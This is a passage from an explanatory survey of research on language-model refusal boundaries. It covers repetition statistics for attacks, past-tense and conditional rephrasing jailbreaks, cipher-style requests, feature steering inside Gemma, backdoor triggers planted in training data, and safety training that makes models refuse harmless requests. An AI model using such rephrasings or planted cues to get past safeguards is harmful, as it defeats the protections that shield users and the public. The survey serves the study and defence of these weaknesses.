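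| Request tested | Refusals in 20 tries | Usual decision | The switch lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8: When should I pick the leaves? | 1 | Answer | 8 and 16 |
| 12: Should I tear basil or chop it? | 19 | Refuse | 8 and 12 |
| 10: How do I dry basil for the winter? | 3 | Answer | 10 and 12 |
| 11: How do I freeze chopped basil? | 16 | Refuse | 10 and 11 |

Four tests with 20 repeats each take 80 queries, while testing all 14 requests between the ends would take 280. The difference grows with the length of the series, because doubling the number of requests adds only one test.

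The requests in this series differ in meaning, so the switch from answering to refusing is not a fault in itself. To look for a fragile boundary, the tester can rewrite the same 16 requests in slang and repeat the search. If the switch moves from between 10 and 11 to between 7 and 8, the assistant answers requests 8, 9 and 10 in plain English but refuses them in slang, so the outcome for those three depends on their wording.

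Noise can send the search in the wrong direction. If the assistant refuses a request 90 percent of the time, a single try gives a misleading result one time in ten. Over four such tests, the chance of at least one misleading result is 34 percent. Repeating each test 20 times almost removes this risk for requests far from the boundary, but helps less near it. At a true refusal rate of 60 percent, 20 tries will produce fewer than ten refusals about 13 percent of the time, and exactly ten another 12 percent.

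Bisection never returns to a half it has discarded, so an early mistake carries through to the result. Suppose the tester had wrongly scored request 8 as a refusal. She would have tested requests 4, 6 and 7, found that the assistant answers them all, and reported a switch between 7 and 8. She can catch such an error by retesting the requests on either side of the reported switch, which takes another 40 queries here. The assistant would usually answer request 8 in the new tries, which would reveal the mistake.

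More repeats don't help if there are several switches. Suppose request 4 asks how to kill the greenfly on basil, and the word "kill" leads the model to refuse. The series then has three switches, one on each side of request 4 and one between 10 and 11. The four tests in the table don't include request 4, so the result looks the same as before. When the two ends get different decisions, bisection always finds a switch, but it doesn't show whether there are others. As a quick check, the tester could send each of the ten untested requests a few times. An isolated refusal might also mean that her ordering doesn't match what the model responds to, since she ordered the requests by topic and the model may be reacting to a word.

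### Why a small failure rate matters over many tries

An attacker who repeats a prompt needs only one success. If a safeguard fails with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 5 percent, the chance of at least one failure in ten tries is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. For a failure rate of 1 percent, Nguyen and colleagues put the chance at about 60 percent after 90 tries and 98 percent after 400.

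The same arithmetic limits what a tester can conclude when every try ends in a refusal. If the true failure rate is 5 percent, she has a 60 percent chance of seeing ten refusals in ten tries. Even after 20 refusals in 20 tries, the Wilson interval for the failure rate extends to 16 percent.

It also makes comparisons unfair when attacks get different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examined an earlier study in which an attack that varies the sampling settings scored 89 percent against Llama 2 13B with 392 tries per request, while a rival scored 31 percent with one try per request. An attack that worked on 1 percent of tries would reach 98 percent with 392 tries.

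The natural control is therefore to send the unchanged request as many times as the attack is tried. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a very high temperature, and the model gave at least one successful reply to 83 percent of them. In a separate study, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88 percent with about as many tries. The two studies used different judges, and some of the supposedly harmful requests were innocuous, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that repetition may account for much of an attack's apparent success on an older model.

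The formula also applies to a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly marks 1 percent of safe replies as harmful, and its errors are independent, 50 safe replies to the same request will produce at least one false success 39.5 percent of the time. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unchanged requests 100 times each to Llama 2 7B. The phrase search found at least one success for every request, and the language model judge found one for half of them. An informal reading of the replies suggested that about 42 percent of the requests had a success. In the main experiment, which used one reply per request, none of the judges had found any successes. Llama 2 evidently sometimes answers requests that it usually refuses, but the measured share depends on how the replies are judged.

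### When tries are not independent

The formula can give the wrong result if *p* is an average over many requests. Suppose a safeguard has an average failure rate of 5 percent. It might fail on 5 percent of tries for every request, or it might always fail on one request in 20 and never on the rest. A tester who tries each request once can't distinguish these cases, but repeating the requests would give very different results.

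| How failure rates vary between requests | One try | Ten tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent for every request | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| Widely spread, with an average of 5 percent | 5% | 31% | 71% |
| One request in 20 always fails, the rest never do | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The middle row uses a *beta distribution* (with parameters 0.5 and 9.5), a standard way to describe how a probability varies across cases. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses this type of distribution to distinguish two situations. If an attacker picks a new random request for every try, the simple formula holds with the average failure rate. If she keeps trying the same request, the chance that the safeguard has not yet failed falls much more slowly, as a power of the number of tries. This is because she may have picked a request on which the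 safeguard almost never fails, and each refusal makes that more likely.

Real models seem to vary widely between requests. Across the four models that Larsen tested, 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request produced at least one full answer in 20 runs. For these, the median expected number of queries needed to get a full answer was two. The other 87 percent never produced one, so a single average would describe neither group well.

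Sampling settings can also change how failure rates are distributed across requests. On Llama 2, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the average success rate of a single try stayed around 20 percent at all but the highest temperatures. Raising the temperature still increased the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries, because it moved more requests from a success rate near zero to a slightly higher one. At temperature zero, extra tries may add almost nothing. Larsen's Llama model gave exactly the same text with all five seeds for 73.4 percent of requests. Twenty identical refusals carry about as much information as one, so a Wilson interval calculated from them would be far too narrow.

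Tries can also affect each other. If an attacker repeats a request within one conversation, the earlier refusals stay in the model's context and may make it more likely to refuse again. An operator who notices the traffic may tighten the safeguards or close the account. Both would make later tries less likely to succeed than the formula predicts. An attacker who learns from the replies and adjusts her next prompt can raise the chance of success. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in February 2026 that an automated black-box search had succeeded against the strongest deployed classifiers.

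### An audit of refusals in two GPT-4-series models

These controls affect how to interpret an audit of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, two OpenAI models that newer ones have since superseded. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) began with 66 requests for malicious code or text that GPT-4.1 had refused and 65 that GPT-4o had refused. He then wrote 25 variants of each, using five kinds of change, such as giving the model a role or making the request hypothetical. He labelled the replies by hand as refusals, partial answers or full answers, and counted partial and full answers as escapes.

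| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Variants with a usable reply | 1,649 | 1,625 |
| Refused | 94.7% | 95.6% |
| Base prompts with at least one escape | 31.8% | 27.7% |
| Escapes for ransom notes and similar text | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Escapes for keylogger code | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| Escapes for other malware code | 0% | 0% |

Heverin argues that overall refusal rates hide a good deal of local variation. Escapes were concentrated on particular requests. If every variant for GPT-4.1 had the same 5.3 percent chance of escape, about 74 percent of base prompts would have had at least one escape among their 25 variants. Only 31.8 percent did, with about four escapes each. The kind of change made to a prompt had a statistically detectable but small effect on whether it escaped. The content of the request was a much better predictor, so these models apparently had weak spots around certain requests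 but not others.

It is harder to say whether the wording caused the escapes, because Heverin reports one reply per variant and no repeats of the unchanged prompts. Some base prompts may have been so close to the boundary that the model could refuse them on the first try and answer them on a later one by chance. If he had sent each unchanged prompt 25 times, he could have compared the number of escapes with and without rewording.

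Some of the study's changes to the prompts also altered their meaning. One kind of change asked for a high-level description without operational detail, and another moved the request towards general concepts. Both made the request milder, so a model that answers the new version may be drawing a sensible distinction. The study is therefore good evidence that one refusal doesn't establish how a model will treat similar requests, but weaker evidence that the boundaries are fragile.

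### Finding the words that matter from replies alone

A tester who suspects that a single word determines whether the model refuses can replace the words of a prompt one at a time. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) develops this idea into a statistical procedure that uses the whole reply, not only whether the model refused.

1. Choose a word and replace it with a close substitute. The researchers had GPT-4 suggest synonyms.
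2. Collect many replies to the original prompt and to the altered one. Their sample code collects 40 of each.
3. Convert every reply into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that two replies with the same content in different words end up close together.
4. Calculate how far apart the two sets of replies are.
5. Repeat for other substitutes and other words, then rank the words by the size of their effect.

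The fourth step uses a measure called the *energy distance*:

energy distance = 2 × average distance between the sets − average distance within the first set − average distance within the second set

Subtracting the distances within each set accounts for chance, because replies to the same prompt also differ from each other. If the substitute has no effect, the result should be close to zero. To judge whether a larger value could be due to chance, the procedure pools the replies, splits them at random into two groups, and recalculates the distance. It does this 500 times. If fewer than 5 percent of the random splits give a distance as large as the real one, the word counts as having a significant effect.

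Testing the nine words in "When is my old Bramley due for a haircut?" with three substitutes each and 40 replies per version would take 1,120 queries, including 40 for the original. The tester should also expect false alarms. If none of the nine words mattered and she ran one independent test on each at the 5 percent level, she would have a 37 percent chance of finding at least one "significant" word. The formula is the same as for repeated attacks, with a false alarm in place of a jailbreak.

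Rauba and colleagues presented examples in law and medicine and compared word rankings across seven models. The rankings had little in common. On a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship, the rankings for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.14, and the closest pair of models scored 0.44. The researchers concluded that models are sensitive to different words. If so, a tester has to start again with each model.

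Some of the disagreement may be noise, however. In the medical example, none of the five highest-ranked words had a significant effect, and when all the effects are that small, their order is largely due to chance. The rankings became more stable as the researchers collected more replies. Comparing two fresh sets of replies from the same model would show how much agreement is possible at a given sample size, which would make the 0.14 easier to interpret.

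The substitutes may not preserve the prompt's meaning. In a prompt about insider trading, the replacements for "accused" included "charged" and "indicted". These words have different legal meanings, so a different reply may be correct.

A word can also affect the content of a reply without affecting the decision to give one. If the tester replaces "Bramley" with "cherry", the assistant should change its advice, because gardeners usually prune cherries in summer and apples in winter. The procedure would rank the word as important even though it doesn't affect refusal. To study the boundary itself, she can keep the substitutions but compare refusal rates instead of embeddings. That version would pick out "haircut", where changing one word lowered the refusal rate from 95 to 55 percent, and would ignore "Bramley" if the assistant refused equally often for both trees.

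## Why does the form of a request change the decision?

When the tester replaced "haircut" with "trim", she changed the form of the question but kept its meaning. Form also includes layout, punctuation and grammar, any of which can change what a language model does. Researchers first measured the effect on ordinary tests, where every question has a known right answer and nobody has to judge what counts as harmful.

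### Layout and punctuation in ordinary tests

Many tests place a few solved examples in the prompt before the question. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only the layout of such prompts: the capitalization of labels such as "Passage", the character between a label and its text, the spacing, and the numbering of the options. For each of 53 tasks, they measured the *spread*, the gap between a model's accuracy with its best and worst layouts. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76, on LLaMA-2-13B. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. A layout that worked well for one model often worked badly for another.

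Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the symbol separating the solved examples in the prompt, and tried 30 different ones. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, scores varied by 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. Larger size didn't reduce the variation, which on a test of common sense was 40 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 29.1 for the 8-billion version. Naming the separator in the prompt helped, raising Qwen's MMLU score by 14.2 points.

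GPT-4o had the largest MMLU spread, scoring 78.6 percent with "@" between the examples and 33.0 percent with "?". Its average over all the separators was 69.3 percent, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, which implies that the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. GPT-4o was fairly steady across most separators but failed badly on one, which a tester who tried only five or six could easily have missed.

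### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Some of these gaps may come from how researchers score the answers. One common method compares the probabilities that the model gives to the option letters, and another searches the reply for an answer in a fixed format. If a model correctly replies "the second one" when the scorer expects "B", the answer is marked wrong. Some layouts make such replies more likely.

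*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 versions of the instructions and used a language model to judge whether each answer was right. On a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across the 12 versions fell from 0.28 with the usual scoring to 0.005 with the judge. On a mathematics test, where the usual scorer already recognised equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similar results. The criticism applies directly to Sclar and colleagues, who mostly scored models by the probabilities of the answer options. It is less clear how far the criticism applies to the separator results, because Hua and colleagues didn't vary the separators.

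A steady average can also hide changes in individual answers. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each test under all 12 versions. For 27 percent of the questions, the answers were right under some versions and wrong under others. Someone comparing two models can ignore these changes if they cancel out, but an attacker can exploit any one of them.

Newer models still respond to irrelevant text. *Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) used an automated black-box search to find system prompts that affected test scores without mentioning the task or how to solve it. On school mathematics problems, Qwen3.5 27B scored 92.0 percent with such a prompt, compared with 83.1 percent when told to reason step by step. Other unrelated prompts made models favour the first option in multiple-choice questions. Rigid scoring may explain some of the accuracy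 gain, but it can't easily explain the preference for the first option.

### How prompts with the same meaning drift apart

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked for an explanation inside the models. They treated a model as a function that turns a hidden state into the log probability of the next token. If two prompts have similar hidden states, there is an approximate limit on how much their outputs can differ:

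|difference in log probability| ≤ size of gradient × distance between hidden states

The limit is close to zero only if the gradient or the distance is small. An image classifier tends to bring different pictures of the same object closer together through most of its layers, but Liu and Chu found that language models moved prompts with the same meaning further apart. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. If the gradient had size 0.02 (a made-up value), a distance of 70 would give a limit of 1.4, so the same next token could be about four times as likely after one prompt as after the other.

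The actual difference can be small even when the limit is high, and the approximation is reliable only when the two hidden states are close. The distance between them would also grow if hidden states became larger from layer to layer without changing direction. Liu and Chu got better evidence by forcing the two hidden states to match at a chosen layer, which made the model's outputs less sensitive to the wording. They also found that the instructions around a question usually had more effect on the raw output scores than the question itself. Their models had at most 4 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

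This research studied test answers, not refusals. But a model computes a refusal from the same hidden states as any other reply, so the form of a request probably affects refusals too.

### The past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that rephrasing harmful requests as questions about the past greatly reduced refusals. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 requests this way and sent the questions to several models of the time. GPT-4o answered 1 percent of the direct requests. When each request had 20 tries, with a new past-tense version for every try, it answered 88 percent at least once. Repetition explains part of the increase, but the success rate was already 57 percent on the first try. The 20-try rate was 88 percent when GPT-4 judged the answers and 65 percent when Llama 3 70B did.

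Questions about the future were less effective. With 20 tries, they succeeded on 61 percent of requests to GPT-4o. They succeeded on only 5 percent of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had answered 53 percent of the past-tense versions. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that models may treat questions about history as less harmful, or that safety training may include more examples of harmful requests about future or hypothetical events. The separate filters in front of OpenAI's o1 models had a similar weakness, blocking 78 percent of the present-tense requests but only 27 percent of the past-tense ones.

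Changing the tense may also change a request's meaning. "How did people prune apple trees?" could be a question about Victorian orchards, and a history lesson would answer it without helping anyone prune a tree. A model could reasonably answer the past-tense version of a harmful request in general terms. If the judge counted such replies as harmful, the success rate would overstate the problem. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed that the o1 models' replies were often too generic to be much use to an attacker.

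The rewriting changed the tense and also turned commands into questions, so the study can't show how much of the effect came from each change.

### Eight grammatical forms

In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) varied the form of requests separately from their harmfulness. Grammatical *mood* is the form that makes a sentence a command, question, statement or conditional. The researchers started with 100 harmful requests written as commands and had a language model rewrite each in seven other forms. They did the same with 100 harmless requests that looked harmful and covered similar topics.

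The table gives a harmless example of each form. The last two columns show results for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, based on one reply per request.

| Form | Harmless example | Harmful requests answered, of 100 | Harmless requests refused, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperative | Explain how to prune an apple tree. | 0 | 25 |
| Statement | I'd like to know how to prune an apple tree. | 2 | 30 |
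| Question, present | How do people prune an apple tree? | 11 | 16 |
| Question, past | How did people prune an apple tree? | 17 | 17 |
| Question, future | How will people prune an apple tree? | 12 | 16 |
| Question, passive | How is an apple tree pruned? | 10 | 8 |
| Conditional | If someone wanted to prune an apple tree, how would they do it? | 24 | 8 |
| Noun phrase | The pruning of an apple tree | 21 | 13 |

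Rephrasing commands as present-tense questions raised the number of harmful answers from 0 to 11, and putting those questions in the past tense raised it to 17. The switch from command to question therefore had a larger effect on this model than the change of tense.

Compared with commands, conditional requests produced 24 more harmful answers but 17 fewer false refusals. The change in form largely moved the model's boundary, trading one kind of error for the other, much as the command form did in the earlier toy score. Form also affected the total number of errors, which was 18 for passive questions and 25 for commands.

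In their main test, Klerings and colleagues tried each harmful request ten times in every form on each of 16 open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. An attack counted as successful if at least one of the ten replies was harmful. The conditional form had the highest attack success rate on every model. Its rate exceeded that of the imperative by 15 percentage points on Tulu 3 70B, the smallest gap, and by 71 points on Apertus 8B, the largest. In three of the eight model families, the larger model had the bigger gap.

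This comparison avoids two problems with the past-tense study. Commands got as many tries as the other forms, so repetition can't explain the gap. The automated judge also seems more likely to undercount harmful answers than to overcount them. Its labels matched the researchers' on 91.7 percent of 120 replies, and in nine of the ten disagreements it had marked an answer as a refusal. Picking the worst of seven forms can make an effect look larger than it is, but the same form is very unlikely to have been the worst for all 16 models by chance.

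The rewriting may not have preserved the meaning of every request. The researchers checked the grammar of the new versions, but they don't describe a blind check of whether two versions called for the same answer. For example, "Write a poem about basil" is a request for a poem, while "How would someone write a poem about basil?" is a request for advice. Some of the original requests were for a piece of writing, so a similar shift could account for part of the gap. The tests were also only in English, and none of the models was a commercial system of 2026.

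### Searching the model for a grammar signal

To find out whether grammar itself affected refusal, Klerings and colleagues looked inside Gemma 2 2B. A hidden state mixes information about topic, tone, grammar and much else in one list of numbers. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to split that mixture into separate *features*, each with its own direction in the space of hidden states:

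hidden state ≈ strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + … + constant

The first half of the network calculates a strength for every feature, and the second half uses these strengths to rebuild the hidden state. Training rewards an accurate copy but penalises using many features at once, so most strengths are zero for any given text. The network has many more features than a hidden state has numbers, so it can represent more concepts than there are numbers.

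Suppose the hidden states of the garden centre's assistant again have two numbers, and the autoencoder has learnt three directions: (1, 0) for gardening, (0, 1) for questions and (0.6, 0.8) for polite gardening questions. It could rebuild the hidden state (3, 4) from 3 units of the first and 4 of the second, or from 5 units of the third, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The penalty favours using the third direction alone because that takes only one feature.

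Feature labels come from outside the autoencoder. A language model wrote the labels for Gemma's features, and Klerings and colleagues treat them only as rough guides. They used four steps to choose a feature to test.

1. They took harmful conditional requests that Gemma had answered, since these probably lay close to the boundary.
2. They used gradients to calculate how much strengthening each feature in an early layer would increase the model's refusal signal, measured along the refusal direction.
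3. They kept features that were more active in commands than in conditional sentences, judging this on separate texts unrelated to the harmful requests.
4. They read the labels of the 50 best candidates in each layer and picked those that seemed to concern grammar or phrasing.

Their main example is a feature in layer 5 labeled as relating to imperative verbs and commands. Across the seven other forms, Gemma had answered 97 harmful requests. When the researchers strengthened the feature by adding its direction to the hidden states at every token of the prompt, the model refused all 97. Three random features, added with the same strength setting, produced refusals in 18 percent of cases on average.

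Weakening the feature had much less effect. Gemma had refused all 100 harmful commands, and it stopped refusing 23 of them when the researchers subtracted the feature. Most of the new replies were harmless, such as an essay that argued the opposite side from the one requested. Only 8 of the 100 commands got a harmful answer.

The results support the claim that something about phrasing helps to cause refusal, but they don't show that the imperative mood is responsible. Strengthening two features whose labels mention "how to" phrases also turned more than 90 percent of the answers into refusals. Such phrases are common in questions, so these features may respond to any request for instructions, however the user phrases it. Klerings and colleagues found similar features in two larger models, labeled "instructions" and "phrases related to getting guidance or instructions", and strengthening them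 produced refusals in 97 and 98 percent of cases.

The random features were also a weak control. The researchers had chosen the imperative feature because it increased the refusal signal, then set its strength to increase that signal as much as possible. They did neither for the random features. A harder test would compare the imperative feature with features that increase the refusal signal equally but are unrelated to phrasing. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that directions used to steer other behaviour can partly overlap with the refusal direction, which gives a reason for this concern.

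The imperative signal seems to make refusal more likely without being required for it. Klerings and colleagues describe it as necessary but not sufficient for refusal. "Necessary" is too strong, because Gemma refused 603 of the 700 harmful requests that weren't phrased as commands. The evidence does support "not sufficient", since three larger models refused almost none of 60 everyday requests phrased as commands.

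### Does the model still recognise the harm?

A model that answers a harmful conditional request may still detect the harm or, as in the last row of the toy table, miss it. Klerings and colleagues argue that it still detects the harm, using an activation probe based on averages. For each layer, they averaged the hidden states over all the tokens in a prompt, then calculated

score = similarity to average harmful prompt − similarity to average harmless prompt

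They averaged this score over all layers and labelled the prompt harmful if the result was zero or more. They calculated the averages from 70 percent of the commands and tested the probe on the remaining 30 percent, in all eight forms. Accuracy was about 70 percent for commands and similar for the other forms, so they concluded that recognition of harm stayed intact.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Guessing would be right half the time, so the probe captures only a weak signal of harm. Its accuracy can stay at 70 percent while the model's recognition of some requests changes. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, only 24 of the 100 harmful requests went from refused to answered when phrased in the conditional. If the probe also failed on those 24, the flips would be failures of recognition, and the overall accuracy might not reveal it. A more direct test would compare the probe's scores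 for the same request in both forms, separately for requests that flipped and requests that didn't.

The probe may understate how well the model represents harm, because averaging over every token and layer can dilute a signal that is clear in only a few places. Zhao and colleagues, for example, found the harm signal at the last token of the request. But a probe can also learn the style of its training prompts instead of harm. *False Sense of Security* (2025), which includes tests on paraphrased instructions, argues that such detectors fail to generalise. Klerings and colleagues reduced that risk by writing the harmful and harmless prompts in the same forms, so that grammatical mood alone couldn't separate them.

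The steering experiment offers some indirect support for their view. Strengthening the imperative feature made the model refuse all of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 55 percent of the harmless ones. The same change affected the two groups differently, so their hidden states must still have differed, perhaps in harmfulness or in something that tends to accompany it, such as topic. Many of these failures probably occur after the model has registered some sign of harm, but neither experiment establishes this for each request that flipped.

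### Training data and a repair

If grammar affects refusal, the effect probably comes from training. Klerings and colleagues checked whether the last sentence of each English prompt in the public training data for three model families was a command or a question. Commands made up 81 to 87 percent of these sentences for Olmo 3, 60 to 82 percent for Tulu 3 and 59 to 81 percent for Apertus, depending on the stage of training. A model trained on such data could learn that commands are the form of request it should sometimes refuse.

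The safety examples complicate this explanation. Those in the Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 training data had a more even mix of commands and questions than the rest of the data, yet both model families still had the weakness. Klerings and colleagues think the commands in the rest of the data outweighed the safety examples.

The researchers tested this explanation by training three chat models from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, using a sample of the Tulu 3 data. The first model's training data had no safety examples, the second's had safety examples phrased only as commands, and the third's had safety examples in varied forms. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that got at least one harmful answer in ten tries.

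| Form of request | No safety examples | Safety examples as commands | Safety examples in varied forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperative | 38 | 0 | 23 |
| Statement | 27 | 5 | 7 |
| Question, present | 69 | 38 | 10 |
| Question, past | 86 | 58 | 10 |
| Question, future | 76 | 40 | 11 |
| Question, passive | 76 | 49 | 13 |
| Conditional | 90 | 85 | 8 |
| Noun phrase | 68 | 56 | 10 |

When all the safety examples were phrased as commands, the model refused every harmful command but still answered 85 percent of the harmful requests phrased as conditionals. Using examples in varied forms reduced that figure to 8 percent, and the average across all eight forms fell from 41 to 12 percent. The model's general ability hardly changed. It scored 63.7 percent on MMLU with the command-only examples and 62.9 percent with the varied ones. This is good evidence that the grammar of the safety examples affects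 which requests a model refuses.

The repair also made the model more vulnerable to commands. Their success rate rose from 0 to 23 percent, making them the most effective form against the repaired model. The success rate of the most effective form therefore fell from 85 percent before the repair to 23 percent after it. Klerings and colleagues suggest that the varied set contained too few harmful commands to counter all the ordinary commands in the rest of the data. They used only a tenth of the original data, so more examples might solve this. They also didn't report false refusals for the three models, so some of the improvement could come from the model refusing more requests of every kind.

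Training a model to refuse harmful requests in the past tense can also make it refuse more harmless requests. In the past-tense study, Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mix of these refusals and ordinary conversations, then tested it on requests outside the training set. When refusals made up 2 percent of the data, the attack success rate fell from 74 to 24 percent, and false refusals on borderline harmless requests rose from 3 to 6 percent. At 5 percent, no attack succeeded, but false refusals reached 22 percent. Developers can remove a known weakness this way, but they need enough harmless examples in the same form to keep the model from refusing requests because of their form.

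Defences designed for other attacks don't necessarily close the gap between commands and the worst form of request. One method, which trains models to return to a refusal even after a harmful reply has begun, reduced the gap only from 25 to 19 percentage points on Gemma 2 9B.

### When abilities extend further than safety training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) offers an older explanation for why safety training might miss whole forms of request, which it calls *mismatched generalisation*. A model learns to understand language from an enormous and varied collection of text, but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. It may therefore understand a request in a form that its safety training never covered, and respond without the usual restrictions. The paper distinguishes this from *competing objectives*, in which an attacker sets the model's training to follow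 instructions against its training to refuse.

Unusual grammar is a mild change of form. Wei and colleagues also described requests written in a code or cipher, requests split into pieces, and requests embedded in another task, such as producing a data file. All of these depend on a gap between what the model can understand and what its safety training covers. For instance, if the garden centre's model can read Morse code, a customer might get an answer about tyre pressure by asking in Morse code, because the model's training to decline off-topic questions used only plain English.

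According to this theory, a larger model isn't automatically safer, because as it learns to interpret more forms of text, it can interpret more requests that its safety training didn't cover. Wei and colleagues therefore argued that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the models they protect. The same applies to guard models, since a small classifier that can't decode a cipher can't judge a request written in it, even if the larger model can.

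The training experiment by Klerings and colleagues fits the theory, since adding the missing forms to the safety examples made the model refuse more requests in those forms. But the theory doesn't predict which forms will fail. Safety examples written only as commands also reduced harmful answers to statements from 27 to 5 percent, but barely helped with conditional requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that refusal training tends to carry over to other languages but not to other tenses, although people would probably expect a new language to be harder.

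*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls mismatched generalisation a prominent hypothesis and says the causes of these failures are not well enough understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new support for the hypothesis from attacks that combine several techniques. The idea behind these attacks is that a model may resist each technique separately but fail when they occur together.

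These failures can look different inside a model even if they share a cause in training. Conditional requests seem to leave at least part of the harm signal in place, whereas the disguised code prompts in Chua and colleagues' study left almost none in Llama before it replied.

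## Which words and phrases act as triggers?

A single word can move a request across a boundary, just as a change of grammar can. Researchers often call such a word a *trigger*, but they use the term for three different things. A *refusal trigger* is an ordinary word or phrase that safety training has tied to refusal, such as "kill" in a question about greenfly. A *universal trigger* is a string found by automated search, and a *backdoor trigger* is a phrase planted in a model's training data.

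In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace and colleagues searched for universal triggers, short strings of tokens that changed a model's output when added to many different inputs. Later researchers searched for prompt endings that would make chat models comply with harmful requests. These strings often look like nonsense, because the search selects them only for their effect on the output. The search usually relies on gradients, but a string found on an open model sometimes works on a closed one.

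A backdoor trigger works because training has linked it to a behaviour. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) created such a link experimentally by replacing "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout a set of training text and training a 7-billion-parameter model on it. The instruction "Think duck duck goose" then produced 17 percent accuracy on a mathematics test, up from 6 percent without the edit and about the same as "Think step by step". In a similar experiment, "chicken" became a cue for careful reasoning, but the model still used the word for the bird elsewhere. An attacker could plant a cue for harmful behaviour in the same way, and a tester who didn't know the phrase would be unlikely to find it by rewording prompts.

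### How an ordinary word becomes a refusal trigger

Safety training can create similar links by accident. Developers fine-tune a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, usually mixed with harmless requests paired with answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the training objective as

loss = α × loss on harmful requests + (1 − α) × loss on harmless requests

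The *loss* measures how far the model is from producing the desired replies, and α sets how much the refusals count. The first term contains no information about which part of a request made it harmful. In one example, a user asks for help creating a video in which actors pose as satisfied customers. Training on this request can teach the model to associate refusal with the deception, but also with "create a video" and "Can you help me".

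To test this, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove only the harmful content from each training request. A request about breaking into an office filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents from the cabinet legally. If GPT-4o refused to answer the new version, they repeated the extraction. They then fine-tuned models on the original harmful requests and tested them on the harmless versions, along with rewrites that were increasingly different from the originals.

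The table shows the percentage of harmless requests refused by a version of Llama 3 8B that someone had modified to refuse very little.

| Harmless test request | Before safety training | Trained on refusals only (α = 1) | Trained on refusals and answers (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remains of a harmful request | 3.6 | 100 | 71.4 |
| Paraphrase of the remains | 3.2 | 100 | 70.6 |
| One detail may be dropped | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 |
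| Several details may be dropped | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 |

The third column is weak evidence about triggers, because a model trained only on refusals may learn to refuse almost everything. In the last column, which is more informative, paraphrasing hardly changed the refusal rate, but dropping details lowered it by up to 26 percentage points. The model seems to have linked refusal to the objects and actions in the training requests as well as their exact wording, although the paraphrases probably kept many of the same nouns.

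Xue and colleagues also compared hidden states in a version of Llama 2 7B trained only on refusals. For each of a set of everyday harmless requests, they found the 5 to 20 most similar remains, using cosine similarity at the last token, averaged over the later layers. Requests that the model refused lay closer to the remains than requests it answered did.

They interpret this as evidence that closeness to a trigger causes the refusal. But the model also refused about 95 percent of the remains, and Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states near the end of a prompt can reflect the coming refusal. Two requests could therefore look similar because the model is about to refuse both, even if they share no words or topics. Measuring similarity before the safety training, or at the words themselves, would help rule this out.

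The wording of refusals in the training data also affects how often a model refuses harmless prompts. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each training refusal into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reason that followed. They then fine-tuned four base models on 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary ones, changing only the form of the refusals. Llama 3.1 8B answered 39 percent of the harmless prompts in XSTest when trained on refusals with both parts, and 71 percent when trained on the reasons alone. Keeping both parts but moving the stock statement to the end of the reply raised the figure from 39 to 60 percent.

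The loss of safety was small. On two sets of harmful requests, Llama complied with 2 percent of each when trained on both parts, and with 2 and 6 percent when trained on reasons alone. Kim and Kim conclude that stock refusals tie a model's decision to superficial words, and they report further analyses of the models' behaviour that support this. The answer rates alone would also fit a simpler explanation, that a model easily learns one fixed opening and overuses it regardless of the request's wording.

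### Scoring a whole vocabulary

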